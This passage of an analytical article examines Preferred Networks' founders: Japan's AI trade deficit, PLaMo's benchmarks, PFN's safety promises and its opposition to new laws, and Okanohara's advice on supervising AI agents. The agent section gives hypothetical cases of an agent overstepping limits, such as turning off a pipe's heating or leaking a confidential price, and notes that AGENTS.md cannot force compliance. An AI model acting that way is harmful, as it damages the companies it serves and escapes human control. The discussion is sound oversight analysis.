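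Of every 100 yen, he assigns 25 to the company that provides the model, 28 to the chip designer, 12 to the chip manufacturer, 15 to the cloud operator, and 20 to electricity, equipment, land and buildings. He warns that these 2025 estimates could be far off. The money that stays in Japan would be the last 20 yen and part of the cloud operator's share, although Japan imports much of the fuel for its power stations.

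A Japanese model running on a Japanese-designed chip, both of which PFN sells, could keep up to another 53 yen in Japan. If TSMC made the chip, the manufacturer's 12 yen would still go abroad. The deficit also doesn't measure what customers get for their money. If they pay more for a weaker model, the deficit shrinks but they are worse off.

Exports would shrink it without that drawback. Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun that he wants Japan to sell AI products to the world as it once sold manufactured goods. PFN already has one candidate, its materials simulator Matlantis. He says more than 150 organizations use it, including Volkswagen and Hyundai.

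### Could foreign models narrow the Japanese language?

An unsigned blog post, *Japan's "Japanese Language Shrinkage" Warning, Why Domestic AI Options Now Matter*, attributes to Okanohara the argument that leading foreign models may gradually "thin out" the Japanese language. According to the post, Japanese may make up only 0.5% or even 0.1% of their training data, so the models may use a narrow range of Japanese expressions. The post doesn't identify the interview or talk it draws on, so the percentages are second-hand. In his April 2026 slides, Okanohara makes a milder claim, that a model needs a considerable amount of Japanese data to preserve the variety of Japanese expression.

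Even 0.1% of a model's training data can be a lot of text. If the total is 30 trillion characters, 0.1% is 30 billion, or 300,000 novels of 100,000 characters each. That should be enough for a model to learn ordinary Japanese, but perhaps not rare expressions. A model needs many rewordings of a fact to store it efficiently, and it may likewise need many examples of a regional idiom. Its language could also be narrow because later training rewards the kind of answer that human testers prefer, and more Japanese text in pretraining would not fix that.

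PFN's own method could cause the same problem. NEDO's summary of a PLaMo project describes a plan to use language models to build a huge new training set, because high-quality data is scarce. Text written by models also tends to repeat certain expressions. PFN has a large new supply of other Japanese text as well. The Information reported that PFN can now train on a state research institute's databases, which contain more than 70 billion pages, and that this could help it beat foreign models.

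Researchers could test the claim by training models on data with different shares of Japanese and comparing the range of expressions the models produce. Okanohara's slides include no such comparison.

### A year behind

In April 2026 Okanohara, citing a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, estimated that Japan was about a year behind the United States in AI, level with South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and that China was only a few months behind. If time horizons grow at the rate he gives, models a year ahead can handle tasks eight times as long. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones. A Japanese company can therefore download a better general-purpose model than any built in Japan.

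In May 2024, Okanohara had sounded more hopeful about competing. He told a trade show that Japanese companies would have a chance because the race was not only about scale. Better data and more efficient designs had made it possible to match GPT-4 with a tenth of the model size and training compute. PFN's 100-billion-parameter model, still in training, had scored 0.71 on Jaster, a standard set of Japanese tests, against 0.77 for GPT-4. But foreign companies can use the same methods on much bigger computers. Okanohara's 2026 case for domestic AI relies mainly on independence, which Japan could gain without catching up. Nishikawa said in 2017 that coming second brings no competitive strength, and by that rule there would be little point in building a model that is a year behind.

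PLaMo's best results are in Japanese, and most come from PFN itself. Okanohara reports that it rivals top foreign models on JFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions in Japanese, but PFN built that benchmark, according to Preferred Networks' slides for the communications ministry. In October 2026 the company released a new translation model, which it describes in *plamo-3-translate* as among the world's best and a few percent of the price of existing services. It also admits that the previous version translated rather freely and occasionally added or left out information.

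The Digital Agency gave PLaMo some outside support in December 2025 by adding PLaMo Translate to Gennai, the government's AI system for its staff. The model is small enough to run on the government's own machines, so officials can translate confidential documents, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN’s PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan’s Government AI Project “Gennai”* (2025). But the agency was looking for Japanese-made models, so PLaMo didn't have to beat foreign ones to be chosen. The Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* praises the translations in nearly the same words as PFN's own publicity and gives no test scores. In February 2026 PFN asked the government to go further and be a launch customer for new AI infrastructure, which PFN said would encourage private investment.

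Some Japanese developers have decided that building models from scratch isn't worth it. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a discussion on an open-source forum, one participant wrote that their company had developed models almost as good as GPT-3.5. The participant said that the company and many others in Japan then switched to using or improving Western models because that was more efficient for their business.

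SoftBank, which builds its own Sarashina models, recommends using both foreign and Japanese models. Its *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* calls foreign models a valid choice for general text and Japanese ones more important for confidential work. The blog post on language attributes a similar position to Okanohara, that Japan doesn't need to make everything itself but should have a domestic option wherever it wants control. PLaMo Translate fits that position because it does one job that ministries want to keep in-house. A general-purpose Japanese model is harder to justify, because Japan would have to pay for each new generation and would still be a year behind.

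## What the founders have said about the dangers of AI

Nishikawa's most direct statement about the dangers of AI is that people were exaggerating them. He made it in February 2018, while chief executive, in a short note to Japan's communications minister on what the government should do about AI. He wrote that inflated hopes for AI, and the alarm that comes with them, were keeping people from understanding it, and that fear of AGI must not make anyone hesitate to use today's deep learning. He also asked the government for standard datasets for evaluating systems such as self-driving cars. These would help with safety, because without a common test it is hard to tell which of two cars drives more safely.

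Okanohara was more cautious in his 2023 book. Yokota quotes his warning that even experts misjudge the limits and dangers of language models, which pick up abilities nobody designed. Developers can only test for abilities they have thought of, so a model can pass every test and still do harm that nobody checked for.

### Safety as a research problem

In May 2024, Okanohara gave the education ministry's panel a list of research topics for language models. He included theoretical guarantees of safety but didn't explain what he meant. Such a guarantee would normally be a mathematical proof that a model never produces a certain kind of output, whatever the input.

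Testing gives much less assurance than a proof. If a developer tries a million typical requests and sees no harmful answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for such requests is below three in a million. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still give up to 30 harmful answers daily. The test also doesn't cover people who want a harmful answer, because they don't send typical requests. A proof would cover their requests too, but someone would first have to define "harmful" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

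He also asked who should judge training data. People still did most of this work, but he expected AI to take over soon, and he called for a way to teach AI the job while staying centred on people. AI judges would let developers remove problematic material from far more text than people can read, but their mistakes would spread to later models. If an AI judge mistook blunt medical warnings for hostile text and removed them, the next model would be trained without them, and that model might become the next judge. His April 2026 slides describe AI preparing training data for AI, but don't address how people stay in charge.

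Okanohara told the same panel that PFN would work with academics and others to check the safety of its new models, including one with 100 billion parameters, before releasing them. PFN released a commercial model, PLaMo Prime, that December. Four months later, the company wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it was still "considering" red-team testing for its language models, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Elsewhere in the report, PFN wrote that it runs these tests "as necessary", so its answers conflict. Academics may have checked the models in other ways, but PFN doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the company kept Okanohara's promise.

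### PFN's case against new laws

The company has made more detailed arguments about regulation than either founder. In September 2024, a government panel asked several organizations whether Japan needed new AI laws, and Shuhei Fujimura spoke for PFN. His job included assisting Nishikawa, then chief executive, and Okanohara, then head of research, but his arguments were not necessarily theirs.

Fujimura said existing laws and voluntary guidelines were enough, according to the panel's minutes (AI制度研究会, 2024). Okanohara helps to shape those guidelines as a panel member. Fujimura argued that companies protect their reputations and customers avoid unethical products, so the government should legislate only where this pressure fails. He also warned that a country that falls behind under strict rules can't catch up.

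PFN also opposed rules based on model size. In its slides for the panel, the company argued that data quality matters more than size, that harm depends on how people use a model, that Japan could hardly enforce such rules against foreign companies, and that the rules would put Japanese developers at a disadvantage.

Okanohara's figures support the argument about data. If better data can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of several tens, a developer can stay under a fixed limit and still match a model above it. The argument about Japanese developers is weaker. According to Okanohara's trade-show slides, PFN trained its 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about eight times as many, so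 a similar rule in Japan would not have affected PFN's model.

The claim that harm depends on use is also hard to reconcile with Okanohara's 2023 warning. If models acquire abilities nobody planned, a regulator can't foresee all their uses. Rules for the largest models are partly meant to address this problem before people discover what a model can do.

PFN does restrict how customers use its products. Its terms forbid them from using PLaMo's output for important decisions about matters such as credit, employment or medical care, and its materials simulator, Matlantis, limits which chemical elements they can simulate. The company told the panel that it was particularly concerned about physical harm, because people could die if an AI running an industrial plant behaved unexpectedly.

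### PFN's AI policy

Preferred Networks' *AI Governance* sets out the company's policy under three mottoes. "Communicate right" is a promise to explain as clearly as possible what a technology can and cannot do. "Fear right" means considering every risk the company can imagine, including risks that society doesn't yet recognize. "See what we don't want to" is a promise to face discoveries that are inconvenient for the company. The company keeps most test results private, which makes the first promise harder to keep.

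In his July 2025 talk *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み*, Kenta Oono, who leads AI governance at PFN, described how the company applies the policy (Oono, 2025). He said a risk assessment committee reviews projects, asks his team to assess the risks from AI, and can order countermeasures. A higher committee, chaired by the chief executive, oversees this work. Nishikawa was chief executive at the time, and Okanohara now holds the post. Unless PFN has changed the arrangement, Okanohara therefore chairs the committee and is responsible for how the company handles these risks as well as for what it sells.

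### The year AI's risks became visible

In his April 2026 talk, Okanohara called the past year the one in which AI's risks became visible. He listed five:

- complaints about the data used to train language models, with Nvidia and Anthropic as examples
- AI companies looking at users' conversations
- decisions made by AI agents, with the Iran war as the example
- the use of generative AI in defence, with the software company Palantir and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples
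- bias in foreign models, and not only Chinese ones

Most of these risks concern what companies and governments do with AI, or who controls it. The risk from agents is different because the system itself can make a bad decision. The slide has no details of what happened in the war.

The list comes just before his case for domestic AI and supports only part of it. If an organization ran a model on its own computers, foreign providers couldn't see its conversations. But that wouldn't settle disputes over training data, and a Japanese agent could make a bad military decision as easily as an American one. For the point about conversations, Okanohara cites a paper in which Anthropic analysed users' requests on a large scale. The paper shows that a provider can learn a lot from what people type, but not that its employees read individual conversations.

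He also treats dangerous abilities largely as a problem of access. He concludes from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos that Japan may be unable to use many future models. He could also have concluded that Japan needs to protect itself from whoever does have them. His one slide on cybersecurity presents PFN's answer, a Japanese AI system that is secure from hardware to software, but doesn't explain how it would withstand an attacker with such a model.

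### How to supervise an AI agent

Okanohara ended the talk with advice on working with agents, AI systems that can answer questions and also take actions such as opening files, running programs or sending messages.

He tells people to begin by setting goals and limits. He says that once they can quantify both and measure the result, AI can optimize by itself. The limits are usually harder to write than the goals. If a plant manager tells an agent to cut energy use but forgets to mention that a certain pipe must not freeze, the agent may turn off the pipe's heating.

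People also have to decide what an agent may see and do. Okanohara warns that AI treats confidential and public information alike if it can reach both. His example is OpenClaw, an agent program that he calls useful but very dangerous. An agent that answers suppliers' emails and can read every file in the company might reveal the highest price the company is willing to pay, even if told not to. Letting it open only public documents would prevent this.

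He advises against handing over a large job whole, because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If people split the job into tasks and check each result, they can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Okanohara therefore wants them to keep auditing the work and to step in when necessary, which requires clear reports of what the agent is doing and a way to intervene. He mentions AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions for agents. People can use it to instruct an agent to stop and ask, but it can't force the agent to comply.

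This is sensible advice for today's agents, but if his own price forecast is right, companies will probably be tempted to ignore it. Suppose a task costs 1,000 yen in AI and 500 yen in human checking. If the price of AI falls a hundredfold in a year, the AI will cost 10 yen. The checking will still cost 500 yen, which is 98% of the total, so anyone trying to save money would cut it.

The AutoResearch software he had shown officials earlier in the talk runs experiments overnight without asking whether to continue, so it works with far less checking. This doesn't necessarily contradict his advice, because a researcher can limit the software to one kind of experiment and inspect the results in the morning, though the researcher gives up the chance to step in during the night.

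### The partnership with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries

In April, Okanohara listed the use of AI in defence as a risk. In June, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026), whose products include energy and defence equipment, announced that it would develop AI with PFN for infrastructure and national security. The companies plan machines that can assess a situation and respond autonomously, and also mention predicting when equipment needs maintenance. On 31 August, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries agreed to invest 10 billion yen in PFN, subject to approval by PFN's shareholders.

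Okanohara's comment on the investment, in Preferred Networks' announcement, is mainly about making the technology work. He called the task difficult by world standards and said that AI in these fields has to be reliable, respond in real time and keep running. He also praised his partner's experience in operating equipment safely. The companies jointly wrote that it is essential to understand and control how the AI works.

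Neither Okanohara's comment nor the two announcements set limits on military use, such as excluding weapons or requiring a person to approve the use of force. But they don't announce any weapons either, and software that schedules repairs for a naval ship would also count as national security work.

Some limits may come from the customer. The Japanese defence ministry's guideline on responsible AI, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン* (2025), calls for research on AI in military equipment to comply with the law and fit international discussions on autonomous weapons. Those discussions cover the protection of civilians and appropriate human involvement. The guideline would matter if the two companies developed such equipment for the ministry, but it doesn't establish what PFN itself would refuse to build.

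Okanohara's advice on agents is also harder to follow here. An office worker can read an agent's email before it goes out, but people may not have time to intervene when a machine has to respond in real time. They would have to set the machine's limits beforehand and test them thoroughly.

### Loss of control, extinction and a pause

In the slides, interviews and announcements discussed here, neither founder addresses whether people could lose control of advanced AI, whether it could cause human extinction, or whether developers should pause. Okanohara told the 2024 trade show that hundreds of millions of people might change jobs and that millions of AIs could negotiate contracts with one another instantly, but he presented these as effects on industry. He didn't mention dangers in his November 2026 interview with Gakusei Shinbun either, though a student newspaper's profile of a business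 leader is an unlikely place to discuss them. These omissions don't show that either man has considered the dangers and dismissed them.

He may simply be focusing on harms that PFN can do something about. The company can restrict an agent's permissions or forbid a use of PLaMo, but it can't make an American company pause. Japan is also about a year behind, by Okanohara's estimate, so a danger from the most capable models would probably appear elsewhere first.

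Okanohara explains how to supervise an agent whose work people can check, but not what to do once they can't. This is a notable gap, given how fast he says AI is improving. If the tasks AI can handle double in length every four months and models improve their own training overnight, people will soon struggle to follow what the systems are doing. The safety guarantees he proposed as a research topic in 2024 would be one answer, but they don't appear in his 2026 slides.

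Nishikawa's position is more dated. He advised the minister in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. By 2026, Okanohara was telling officials that AI was already smarter than people in many fields. Nishikawa's later slides and interviews don't indicate whether he would still give the same advice.
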